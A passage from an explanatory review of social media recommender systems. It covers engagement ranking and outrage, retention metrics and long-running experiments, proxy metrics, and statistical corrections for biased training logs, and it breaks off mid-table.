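Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, reports that Epstein described the study as observational and did not want to speculate about the cause of the party difference. A less careful summary of the research in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper, this applies at most to replies, and on average only to Democrats' replies.

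X seems to have thought replies were a problem. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the company's former head of product said that predicting replies had contributed the most to ragebait (posts designed to make people angry), and that X changed the prediction in July 2026. The study's data are from almost two years earlier, so the gap may now be smaller.

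#### Values are only part of what people want

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose the values they wanted their feeds to promote, then reordered the feeds to match. The new order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based order. The researchers conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see.

People also read posts for reasons that have little to do with their values. A football fan may want a score at the top of the feed, though it expresses hardly any values. A ranking that put it there would satisfy the fan but look unrelated to the fan's values. Asking people whether they want to see a particular post, as Milli and colleagues did, is therefore a better test of satisfaction than comparing the post with a list of values.

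### The case for using engagement

Engagement data are far more plentiful than survey answers, so a survey-based model has to extrapolate from the few people who respond, and they may differ from everyone else. For example, people patient enough to fill in questionnaires about a feed may also be more willing to read long articles.

Surveys are also biased. People may claim to want more foreign news because it sounds respectable, and their answers can depend on the wording. Asking whether a post was "worthwhile" probably favours instructive posts over funny ones. A question about a single post also can't capture preferences about the whole feed. Someone might want one post about a war, not ten, yet answer "yes" to each of the ten if asked about them separately. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished the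 content that attracts engagement from the content an ideal feed should prioritise. But they judged a feed by its overall diversity and balance, and weighed values such as trustworthiness and relevance against each other.

A deeper objection is that people can enjoy things they do not endorse. The two-selves model counts only the reflective self's judgement, so in the simplified version the extra items only waste time. If each item instead gave 0.5 units of enjoyment, the benefit of the service with autoplay would rise from 1 to 5.5. If each gave more than 1 unit, the user would be better off with autoplay than without it, even if they said afterwards that they should have gone to bed. Whether engagement ranking harms people therefore depends partly on how much passing enjoyment should count, which is not a question that can be resolved with more behavioural data.

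*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the ones based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more. But they did not feel better off, they considered their time less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. The greater enjoyment supports the defenders of engagement, but the other results suggest that people wanted more from the service than enjoyment.

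The objections to surveys are good reasons not to rank a feed by stated preferences alone, but they do much less to justify any particular set of engagement weights. In Epstein and colleagues' data, likes and reposts agreed with users' values but replies did not, so a company can bring its ranking closer to those values without surveys by changing which behaviour it rewards. People may then use the service less, at least at first.

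### How ranking changes what people post

Engagement ranking can change what people post as well as the order in which posts appear, because people who post want an audience and notice what gets one. If a creator can write either a bicycle guide or an insult in an hour, and the insult reaches three times as many people, some creators will write more insults. Others will not change but will lose followers to those who do. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment" that gradually changes what is available to everyone. The article is a commentary, so it does not measure the size of the effect.

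X shows how creators and platforms respond to each other. When Twitter published its ranking formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that people could use it to game the system. X published a fuller set of weights in August 2026, and within days Hutchinson reported on posting strategies based on them. Copying a post's link had one of the highest weights, so anyone who wanted more reach had a reason to ask readers to copy it.

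According to Mick, X's code now includes a check for "copy link bait". In November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X describes the ranking as ignoring predicted replies to a post labelled for reply bait. Mick believes this rule is active but could not confirm it, because one of the switches that control it is missing from the public code. X has also built, but not turned on, a 70% penalty for posts from strangers that get unusually many reposts relative to their likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this pattern "negativity" in the code.

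Such rules can remove crude appeals for engagement, such as "reply if you agree", which are easy to detect, but they do not remove the incentive behind them. Someone can still post a slightly unfair claim because they know people will correct it, and this is much harder to distinguish from an honest mistake.

Experiments can also underestimate the effect of ranking because creators change what they post in response to it. Suppose 20% of the posts in a chronological feed are provocative, compared with 40% in the engagement-ranked feed. Over the next year, creators adapt, and the shares rise to 50% and 65%. A researcher who then compares the feeds will find a gap of 15 percentage points instead of 20 and might conclude that the algorithm now does less harm, although both feeds have become more provocative. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their chronological baseline has this weakness.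 It also affects the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, which changed some users' feeds while everyone else kept posting for an audience that mostly used the algorithmic feed.

If a service began to reward posts that users call worthwhile, creators might make more of them, and the benefit would be greater than researchers could measure by reordering existing posts. Creators might instead learn to make posts that only look worthwhile. To find out, researchers would have to change the ranking for an entire community, including the people who post, and give them time to adapt.

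## When more engagement today means fewer users later

A change to a recommender can raise engagement today and still cost the service users over the following months. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe retention as a measure of people's active choice to use a platform. Services calculate it in several ways:

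- Day-N retention is the share of people active on one day who are active again N days later, usually one or seven.
- Daily, weekly and monthly active users are the numbers of different people who use the service in each period.
- Churn is the share of users who stop. In an experiment on the job site Wantedly Visit, *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) counted users as churned if they had been active before the four-week test but not once during it.
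- Return time is the gap between the end of one session and the start of the next.

These measures can give different results for the same user. Someone who looks for recipes every Saturday never churns and always returns after seven days, but never returns the next day.

### A calmer feed with more total use

Suppose a user spends m minutes a day on a service and returns the next day with probability r. If they don't return, they have left for good. The expected number of days is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − r), so:

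expected total use = m ÷ (1 − r)

People spend 30 minutes a day on version A of a feed, and 80% return each day. They spend 27 minutes a day on version B, but 83% return.

| Minutes per user after | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30 | 27 |
| 7 days | 118.5 | 115.7 |
| 10 days | 133.9 | 134.2 |
| No time limit | 150 | 158.8 |

A company that tested the two versions for a day or a week would choose A, but B overtakes it on the tenth day. In this example, losing three minutes a day is worthwhile if the chance of return rises above 82%.

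Real users skip days and come back, so no company could apply this formula directly, but it shows why small changes in retention matter most to services with loyal users. If r rises from 0.98 to 0.99, expected use doubles.

### Why retention is hard to optimise

A session can produce hundreds of records of clicks and watch time, but only one of whether the user came back the next day. Most changes to a recommender also have little effect on whether users return. *LIGE-GR* (2026) reports that when Meta tested a new model on Instagram's short videos, time spent on them rose by 1.14%, while Instagram's daily users rose by 0.05%. On Facebook, time spent on short videos rose by 0.72% and daily users by 0.01%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Time rose more than daily users partly because the time figures cover only short videos, and people also open both apps for other reasons.

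Detecting such small effects requires very large tests. If 80% of users return the next day, a company needs roughly ten million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80.05%. It needs fewer if it averages over several days and adjusts for each person's earlier habits.

The effect also takes time to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. Participants said that on social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, a one-week test will capture about 15% of the eventual effect and a two-week test about 28%.

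Even when users do return, it is hard to tell which item brought them back. The short-video service in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* shows the average user about 400 videos a day. Any of them could have prompted the return, and so could something unrelated to the service, such as a rainy evening or a message from a friend.

### When short tests give the wrong answer

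Some of the best early evidence comes from advertising. Showing more ads raises revenue immediately, but people who see too many poor ones may learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated this learned response from the immediate effect. Google showed two groups different ads for months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned.

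This method gives no answer until the end, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a daily comparison. Each day they showed the new ads to a fresh random sample of people who normally saw the old ones, and compared them with people who had been seeing the new ads for weeks. Google then halved the number of ads in its mobile search results over two years, which they say benefited both users and the business. They mainly measured willingness to click on ads rather than retention, but the same designs can measure changes in how often people visit.

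Ads may matter less on other services. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) reports a nine-year Facebook experiment that found no significant difference in how much users with and without ads benefited from the service.

Facebook tested sending one group of people only the few notifications it expected them to rate most highly. Visits fell at first. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes a post by Meta's analysts, who kept the test running for a year. By then, the group was using Facebook more than people who received the usual number of notifications, probably because people pay less attention to notifications once most of them are trivial. Instagram later used a model to select notifications that would cause a visit, rather than those people would merely click. Meta (2022) reports that this greatly reduced the number Instagram sent without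 reducing engagement.

The table adds two reversals involving the quality of content, which both Cunningham and colleagues and Sigerson and colleagues describe.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent fewer notifications | Less use | More use after a year |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered within three months and rose above the comparison group's |
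| Facebook removed some quality signals from one group's ranking | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |

In the last case, ending the penalties for clickbait and pages built mainly to show ads had the biggest early effect. Readers click on a misleading headline before it disappoints them, so the benefit to the service appears first.

Participants in the 2026 workshop nevertheless thought such reversals were rare. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is reassuring about Netflix's ordinary tests, but two months is too short to reveal a reversal like the one on Facebook, which took up to two years. Companies also tend to stop tests with large effects early, so the long tests that exist are not representative. Platforms with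 more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests a year, so if 5% of decisions would change after two months, that is at least 500 a year, though many would change only because a result was no longer statistically significant.

The evidence also does not suggest that services would keep more users by abandoning engagement ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and that these users spent much less time on the service and returned less often. In Twitter's long-running test, users on the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The ranking systems in these comparisons also used quality signals, so the results do not isolate the effect of predicted engagement.

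The 2024 review concludes that companies can improve retention further by adding other signals. Participants generally believed that many quality scores helped, and that effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, were better signs of lasting use than quick ones. Several platforms had found that the predictions of at least one survey-answer model correlated with long-term retention, but the researchers knew of no clear public evidence for this. One platform's predictions correlated only weakly with people's actual answers, at about 0.2. Much of the review relies on private company experience, so outsiders cannot check how often these signals failed.

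### Predicting retention from early behaviour

Because retention takes so long to measure, companies often use a stand-in, usually called a surrogate or proxy. They train a model on past users to predict long-term retention from things they can measure within days, such as saves, watch time and return visits. They then launch whichever version of the recommender has the higher predicted retention.

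Suppose users who save an item are 10 percentage points more likely to be active in six months, and a new feed raises the share of users who save something from 20% to 22%. The model then predicts a retention gain of 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 percentage points. But people with more free time may both save more and return more. If so, persuading other people to save an item might not improve retention.

Sigerson and colleagues reported that, in a 21-month experiment with ad levels on the music service Pandora, predictions based on observed behaviour were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Companies can instead use earlier experiments to learn which early changes preceded later gains, but this requires many long experiments, and few companies have enough.

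A proxy for long-term retention can also stop predicting it once a company tries to raise the proxy. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team could send everyone a notification on day 7. More people would open the app that day, but opening it would no longer be a sign that they liked the service. Workshop participants often preferred the simplest proxy, the early effect on retention itself. This is harder to manipulate without changing what the company cares about, although an effect that takes months to develop will still look small early on.

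Some companies train their recommenders on stand-ins for long-term outcomes. According to *GenRec* (2026), Netflix gives more weight to kinds of engagement that its reward models associate with long-term satisfaction, because the true long-term measures are "noisy and delayed". *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest model trained to favour images and links, called Pins, that users would save and later revisit. In a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, clicks on revisited Pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. A revisit is closer to retention than an ordinary click, but it can happen on the same day as the save.

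### Keeping a group out of the change

A long-run holdout group is a random set of users from whom a company withholds one or more changes for months or years. The company compares their retention with everyone else's. This gives it a measured outcome for setting goals and checking the proxy metrics it uses in place of retention, though the method does not itself optimise the feed.

In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a holdout to test whether showing new content was worthwhile for Pinterest. New Pins have little engagement history, so showing them is risky at first. One group could see only Pins created before the experiment began, while the other could also see new ones. To keep the catalogues the same size, the researchers randomly removed an equal amount of content for the second group. They report that showing new Pins reduced engagement in the short term,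 but that a later gain in retention outweighed this loss.

Holdouts are slow, and they are expensive because engineers have to maintain an old version of the system. Some users also miss out on improvements. A year-long holdout measures the combined effect of that year's changes, but not the effect of each one. Like other experiments that change only some users' feeds, it can also miss effects on creators. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) still recommends requiring platforms to run holdouts for at least 12 months and publish the combined results, which would let outsiders see at least some of the evidence that companies now keep private.

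### Training on the time until users return

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that bring the most reward over many steps. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) applied it to how long users take to return to Kuaishou.

Their model takes a user's profile, recent behaviour and the available videos. It outputs eight weights between 0 and 4 for predictions such as watch time, likes and comments. The app ranks videos by the weighted sum and shows the top six. Unlike the constants in X's code, these weights can differ from one user or moment to the next. The aim is to minimise

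T₁ + 0.95 × T₂ + 0.95² × T₃ + …

where T₁ is the gap after the first session, T₂ the gap after the second, and so on. Gaps of 10, 8 and 6 hours add up to about 23, while three gaps of 12 hours add up to about 34.

Return times are noisy, so Cai and colleagues divided each one by the expected return time. They trained separate models for very active and less active users, whose habits differ greatly. They also rewarded the models for immediate watch time and interactions, because feedback that arrives hours later is hard to learn from.

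In a live test against a standard automated search for weights, the system increased how often people opened the app by 0.45% after about 100 days, and daily users by 0.2%. It raised next-day retention by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. The system also rewarded watch time, so the live test does not show how much of these gains came from training on return time. In a simulation based on Kuaishou data, the basic version, trained only on return time, reduced the average time to return from 2.04 days to 1.96, and the full version reduced it to 1.89.

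Another weakness of the method is that it may treat a month away the same as a few days away, because the researchers capped the adjusted return time at 3. The cap keeps a few extreme cases from dominating the training, but it also reduces the penalty for nearly losing a user. The method also scores someone who checks the app every half hour above someone who enjoys one long session every evening.

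### What preceded lasting use at Pinterest

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, looked for early behaviour that precedes lasting use. They studied Pinterest users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% moved to lasting engagement, which they defined as being active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks.

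The researchers examined what these people did on the day between the two periods. Raw counts are misleading because people who see more Pins have more chances to click, so the researchers also divided each count by the number of Pins seen and subtracted that person's usual rate. For example, a user who normally clicks on two of 20 Pins might click on ten of 200, so their clicks rise fivefold while their click rate falls from 10% to 5%.

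The table compares this measure with one that ranks the day's activity against the person's own history without adjusting for the number of Pins seen. The signs show whether each signal was associated with more or less lasting use.

| Signal | Ranked against own history | Adjusted for Pins seen |
|---|---|---|
| Light engagement with many categories | + | − |
| Clicks on Pins | + | − |
| Variety of starting points for exploring related Pins | + | − |
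| Use of several parts of the app, such as search and the home feed | + | − |
| Exploring from one Pin to related ones | + | + |
| Saves | + | + |
| Deep engagement with varied content | + | + |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the signals that change sign mostly reflect broad but shallow browsing. This is plausible, but the adjustment itself may cause some of the sign changes. If people who see more Pins are more likely to return, dividing by the number of Pins will push every signal towards a negative association with returning. Saves and deep engagement stay positive even after the adjustment, so the evidence that they help is stronger than the evidence that shallow clicks do harm.

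These signals might matter because a saved Pin gives someone a reason to return, and a person who has explored both recipes and furniture in depth has two uses for the service. But a person planning a wedding might save dozens of Pins and return daily whatever the recommender does. The prediction model was also only moderately accurate. Given one user who moved to lasting engagement and one who did not, it scored the first higher 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

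#### Testing the signals on users

The researchers then added what they call downstream rewards, which credit a recommendation for what the user does afterwards. One version rewarded later downloads and screenshots, giving less credit to actions later in the session. A second penalised Pins that people opened and left almost immediately without doing anything useful afterwards. A third gave more weight to engagement with content unlike the user's existing interests. Tests on the home feed typically ran for three to four weeks with 1.5% of traffic.

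| Addition to the ranking | Successful sessions | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for quick exits | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Reward for new interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

A similar reward for later saves raised successful sessions by 0.16%. A "successful session" is any visit with an action such as a search, a save or opening a Pin, so it measures engagement as well as whether users return. The researchers also report that weekly users rose by 0.1% when they rewarded deeper sessions and by about 0.11% when they added such rewards to notifications. These results support the rewards, but a test of three or four weeks captures only part of a slow change in retention and does not show that the gains last.

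The first version of the penalty, which treated any exit within one second as a bad sign for every user, failed. Overall engagement on the home feed improved, and a company that looked only at that result would have launched the change. But longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were falling among less active users. The penalty had also moved activity away from other parts of the app. Wang and colleagues found that half a second was a better threshold for less active users. With that change, daily and weekly user numbers trended upward among both less active and more active users.

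### Whether variety makes people return

On Spotify, people with varied tastes are less likely to leave, but that is only a correlation. Holtz and colleagues warned that the narrower podcast listening in their experiment could increase churn, though they did not measure churn. Experiments that change variety directly are more informative.

YouTube tested more varied home page recommendations for more than four months. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the change increased the number of people who watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over time. Because the test was randomised, this is good evidence that more varied recommendations can bring people back. The benefit may come partly from removing near-duplicates, in which case adding unfamiliar subjects might not have the same effect.

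Variety can also drive people away if it makes feeds less relevant. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in which a social media platform replaced personalised posts with random ones for some users. Their feeds became more diverse, but they spent 35% less time on the platform over a month. Users who liked toxic content were especially likely to leave. Random posts differ from personalised ones in more than variety, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of variety either.

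The Pinterest test of new interests falls between these two. It rewarded unfamiliar content only when people engaged with it, and the share of weekly users with at least two kinds of use rose by 0.18%. Successful sessions rose too, but the change also increased saves and clicks, so variety may not have been the cause.

Newer designs aim for both variety and long-term satisfaction. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, Xia, Peng and Wang (2026) use a language model to choose a varied set of categories and reinforcement learning to choose items within them. They report that this gives better long-term satisfaction than earlier methods did, but they tested it only on simulated users, so the result depends on the simulator's rules for when people lose interest and leave.

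The experiments suggest that variety can improve retention when the added items suit the user, but they do not support a general rule that more diverse feeds retain more users.

### Returning out of habit

In the worked example, B's higher return rate could mean that people enjoy the service more or that they have formed a habit they regret. Expected use is 159 minutes under either explanation. As *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes, people may also return because they feel compelled to or have no good alternative.

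Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested for such habits in a randomised experiment. They paid some people to reduce their social media use for a limited period, and use remained lower after the payments stopped. This suggests that social media use is habit-forming, since otherwise it should have returned to its old level. Letting people set limits on their future screen time also substantially reduced use, which suggests that many had been using social media more than they wanted to.

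A habit is not necessarily harmful, and many people are glad to have a habit of reading or exercising. The limits are better evidence of a problem because people chose them for themselves. Allcott and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on the model's assumptions about how people would behave with perfect self-control, which nobody can observe.

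*Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, puts the share at about one-third. Its evidence comes from a field experiment by the same team, so it should not count as an independent replication. A companion brief, described in The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026), argues that many users are caught in a "product market trap". People in this trap use a service because everyone else does, so their retention would look excellent even though they would prefer that nobody used the service.

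How much people value a service may also depend on whether they are currently using it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues found that people valued Facebook less after a period without it. Perhaps they had lost the habit, or found that they did not miss it much. Either way, asking current users what Facebook is worth to them could overstate its benefits.

Measuring retention still reveals some harms that engagement metrics miss. If users delete an app they regret using, as the reflective self in the two-selves model might, a long-running holdout experiment would detect their departure, but it would miss people who feel the same regret and keep coming back. To find them, a service would have to ask users about their time on it, or offer limits that are easy to set and see who uses them.

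## Why the training data misleads and how far it can be corrected

The reactions in a recommender's logs are a biased sample of what users would like. The logs omit a user's opinion of an item if the system never shows it, the user scrolls past without noticing it, or the user notices it but does nothing.

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 would like song A and 100 would like song B. The system shows A near the top of the screen to 400 randomly chosen users, 80% of whom notice it, and B further down to 50 randomly chosen users, 20% of whom notice it. If everyone who notices a song they like presses the like button, A gets about 32 likes and B gets about one.

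Dividing each song's likes by the number of times the system showed it removes only part of the difference. A then has a like rate of 8% and B has 2%, although 10% of users would like each song. The rest of the gap comes from position, and correcting for that too would give 10% for both.

Real systems do not pick users at random, though. If the 400 users who see A are the ones the model expects to enjoy it, A's like rate will be higher than it would be among all users. People who love a song are also more likely to press the like button than people who merely enjoy it.

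Gaps in the data would do little harm if they were random, because the remaining ratings would still be a fair sample of opinion. *PUID* (Li, 2026) uses the usual definitions, under which ratings are missing at random if the chance that one is missing does not depend on the rating itself, and missing not at random if it does. Film ratings are a standard example of data missing not at random, since people tend to rate films they enjoyed and leave the rest unrated. Collecting more ratings in the same way would leave the average just as wrong, and retraining on them reinforces the feedback loop that can narrow what users are shown.

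### Giving under-recorded opinions more weight

Suppose 100 users have seen a film. Half would rate it 5 and half would rate it 1, so the true mean is 3. Users who would give it a 5 record their rating with probability 0.8, and those who would give it a 1 do so with probability 0.2. On average, the log contains 40 ratings of 5 and 10 of 1, which give a mean of 4.2.

The probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 are called propensities. Inverse propensity scoring weights each rating by 1 divided by its propensity, so a fan's rating counts for 1.25 people and a critic's for five. The 40 fans then count as 50 people, as do the 10 critics, and the estimate is 3.0.

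Let N be the number of users, r a rating and p its propensity. The formula is:

inverse propensity estimate = Σ (r ÷ p) ÷ N

The sum covers only the recorded ratings. The estimate is right on average if every propensity is correct and none is zero. A self-normalised version divides by the total weight instead of N:

self-normalised estimate = Σ (r ÷ p) ÷ Σ (1 ÷ p)

This needs the same correct propensities and introduces a small bias, but usually varies less from one sample to the next.

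The doubly robust estimator adds a second model, which guesses every user's rating, including the missing ones. If g is the guess, then:

doubly robust estimate = [Σ g + Σ ((r − g) ÷ p)] ÷ N

The first sum covers all N users, and the second covers the recorded ratings and corrects the guesses. If the guesses are right, the corrections are zero and errors in the propensities have no effect. If the guesses are wrong, the corrections still cancel their errors on average, provided the propensities are right.

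The table applies all three to the film example. In the doubly robust column, the second model is assumed to predict 5 for fans, which is correct, but 2 for critics. The true mean is 3.0 in every row.

| Critics' propensity | Uncorrected mean | Inverse propensity | Self-normalised | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, estimated correctly | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.2, misjudged as 0.4 | 4.2 | 2.75 | 3.67 | 3.25 |
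| Really 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

In the middle row, each critic gets only half the weight they need, so the ten critics stand for 25 people. The inverse propensity estimate still divides by 100, which in effect gives the other 25 critics a rating of 0 and makes the estimate too low. The self-normalised estimate is too high because it leaves those 25 out.

In the last row, no critic records a rating, so there are no critics' ratings to give more weight to. The inverse propensity and doubly robust estimates both miss the true mean by 0.5, and the size of the doubly robust error depends entirely on the guess of 2.

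To train a recommender this way, engineers replace the rating in these formulas with the model's prediction error. Training then minimises an estimate of the model's error over all pairs of users and items, instead of its error on the recorded pairs. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, cite *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel and colleagues, 2016) for the use of such weights in recommenders.

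### Why correct weights may not be enough

Small propensities make the weights large and the estimates unstable. Suppose the critics' propensity is 0.01 and the engineer has the correct figure, so each critic's rating counts for 100 people. If 40 fans record their ratings as before, there is a 61% chance that no critic does, and the inverse propensity estimate is then 2.5. There is a 31% chance that one critic does, which gives 3.5, and two or more critics give at least 4.5. The estimates average 3.0 over many logs, but a company has only one, and none of these results is 3.0.

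Raja and Vats compared the plain and self-normalised estimates in a simulation with 1,000 users and 200 items, where the system was about 148 times as likely to show the most popular item as the least popular. The self-normalised estimates varied less, but this is not guaranteed. In the film example with a propensity of 0.01, the self-normalised estimate would be 5.0 with no critics and 2.3 with one.

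The researchers also penalised extreme weights, which made early training more stable. They knew the exact probabilities because they had simulated the exposure. A real service knows them only if it randomises its recommendations and records the probabilities. A ranker that always shows the six highest-scoring videos gives every video a probability of being shown of either 1 or 0.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, tested weighting in simulations where they could calculate the true average engagement with each category of video. In one difficult case, the system rarely showed some videos to some users. Even with exact propensities, the weighted records were only as informative as about 5% as many equally weighted ones. The weighted estimates of how categories differed had an average error of 0.052, compared with 0.021 for subtracting each user's average engagement,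 which is a biased method. Five times as many records roughly halved the error of the weighted estimates. With limited data, a slightly biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one.

### Causes that nobody recorded

Weighting works in the film example because the engineer can tell fans from critics. If nothing in the users' profiles separated them, the engineer would see only that 50 of 100 users rated the film and would give everyone a propensity of 0.5. Every rating would then have the same weight, and the estimate would be 4.2, the same as without correction.

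The doubly robust estimator fails too. A model trained on the recorded ratings would predict 4.2 for everyone. The fans' 40 ratings are each 0.8 above that prediction and the critics' 10 are each 3.2 below it, so the corrections cancel and the estimate stays at 4.2.

Whatever makes someone a fan is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both whether a reaction is logged and what that reaction is. Li's example is salary, which might influence both what people click on and how they rate it. Some methods use a small amount of randomised data to correct for these factors. Others, including the earlier Robust Deconfounder, assume that the true weight lies within a certain range of the estimated one, and train the recommender to perform well even under the least favourable weights in that range.

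The Robust Deconfounder applies one limit on hidden confounding to all user-item pairs, while Li's method, PUID, sets a separate limit for each pair. When the recorded features predict exposure well, Li assumes that hidden factors matter little and sets a tight limit. This assumption is hard to check because the log doesn't record the hidden factors. Features that predict exposure almost perfectly also push propensities towards 0 or 1, where weighting works worst.

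Li tested the method on shopping data (Coat), music ratings (Yahoo!R3) and short videos (KuaiRec), all of which include unbiased data for testing. The first three columns of results show the chance that the model scores an item the user liked above one they did not like. The last column measures the quality of the top 50 recommendations, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Coat | Yahoo!R3 | KuaiRec | KuaiRec, top 50 |
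|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.661 | 0.587 | 0.678 | 0.662 |
| Inverse propensity | 0.663 | 0.593 | 0.745 | 0.668 |
| Doubly robust | 0.680 | 0.613 | 0.747 | 0.674 |
| Doubly robust with PUID | 0.684 | 0.618 | 0.768 | 0.652 |

Most of the improvement comes from the ordinary corrections, and PUID adds a little. But on KuaiRec, PUID makes the top 50 videos worse than no correction does, and the top of the list is what users see. Li created the biased KuaiRec training data by deleting records from an unbiased set, so the result may not hold for data selected by a real feed.

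### Propensities that change over time

A new phone may appear at the top of every shopping feed in September and hardly anywhere by spring. A single estimate of the phone's chance of being shown, called its propensity, would be too low for September and too high for spring. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates each item's propensity at each moment.

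Their datasets recorded what people chose but not what they saw, so the researchers had to invent plausible exposures. For every item a user chose, they assumed that the system had also shown a similar item, a popular item, and the same item at a slightly different time. The model is trained to distinguish these exposures from random combinations of items and times. Each choice then gets more weight the lower its estimated propensity, and less weight if it followed a long gap. A minimum propensity prevents extreme weights.

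The researchers measured how often the top ten recommendations included the user's next item. The table shows the results for two kinds of recommender on a set of film ratings. One uses attention, the mechanism behind today's language models, and the other uses diffusion, which generates an embedding for the next item by gradually removing noise.

| Method | Attention | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 49.5% | 63.1% |
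| Ordinary propensity weighting | 53.1% | 62.2% |
| New method without time information | 55.5% | 65.8% |
| Full new method | 55.6% | 67.1% |

The full method clearly beat no correction, but accounting for time added little to the attention model's result, and a second measure of ranking quality was slightly better without it. Ordinary weighting made the diffusion model worse. Huang and colleagues also tested on ordinary logs rather than randomised data, so a better score could mean the model got better at predicting what people would come across, not necessarily what they would like.

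### Items that compete with one another

A choice also depends on the alternatives. If someone picks a sandwich from a menu of four items, the sandwich may be their favourite lunch or just the best of a poor selection. A model that doesn't account for the other options shown will overrate items that usually appear beside weak competitors.

Choice models use the whole menu. The most common one, the multinomial logit model, gives each item an appeal V and predicts:

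probability of choosing an item = e^V ÷ Σ e^V

The sum covers every item on offer. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) gives an example with only two items, a strong one with an appeal of 3 and a weak one with an appeal of 1. The model predicts that users will choose the strong item 88.1% of the time. When a third item with an appeal of 2 is added, the prediction becomes 66.5% for the strong item, 9.0% for the weak one and 24.5% for the new one.

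In the multinomial logit model, a new item always draws its share from the other items in proportion to their previous shares. In an alternative, the exponomial model, it draws relatively more from weak items. Both models give the same shares for the original pair and 24.5% for the new item, but the exponomial model predicts that the strong item will then have 70.2% and the weak one 5.3%. A company that uses the wrong model will misjudge how much users like the items.

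Krause and Oosterhuis built a model that learns both users' preferences and the pattern of competition from the data. They tested it on 500 simulated users, who each made up to 500 choices from sets of four items. In one version of the data, 25 items appeared only beside the most popular fifth of items. In another, they appeared only beside the least popular fifth. The simulated users liked the 25 items equally in both versions, so a good model should rank them the same in both.

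When the simulated users followed the exponomial pattern, the items moved by an average of 6.4 places between the versions under the multinomial logit model. They still moved by 2.0 places under the exponomial model, even though it had the right pattern built in, and by 1.6 under the learned model. Showing the 25 items nearly twice as often as the rest moved them by less than one place under all three models, so an item's competitors affected its position more here than how often it appeared.

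All of this data is synthetic, and few real users make 500 choices from menus that a service has fully recorded. The method also needs the options that users passed over, which many logs leave out.

### Stopping a model from learning the old system's habits

Instead of weighting records, engineers can try to stop a model from learning patterns that exist only because of the previous recommender. Suppose a music service has mostly played songs with blue covers to people who rarely skip anything. A new model might learn from the log that blue covers prevent skipping. That pattern would stop holding once the service changed how it matched songs to listeners.

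*Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan et al., 2026) describes how Spotify dealt with this problem. Spotify trained the model's representation of a track to predict how listeners respond, but penalised it for containing information about the listener or the session. The model still receives that information separately, so it can personalise its recommendations, but it is less able to infer who the listener is from the kind of track the old system chose for them.

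The researchers first tested the method on real user and video features with simulated clicks. They gave each video an extra feature that was correlated with the user but had no effect on clicks, then randomised that feature in the test data. They measured the chance that a model would score a clicked video above an unclicked one.

| Method | Feature still correlated with the user | Feature randomised |
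|---|---|---|
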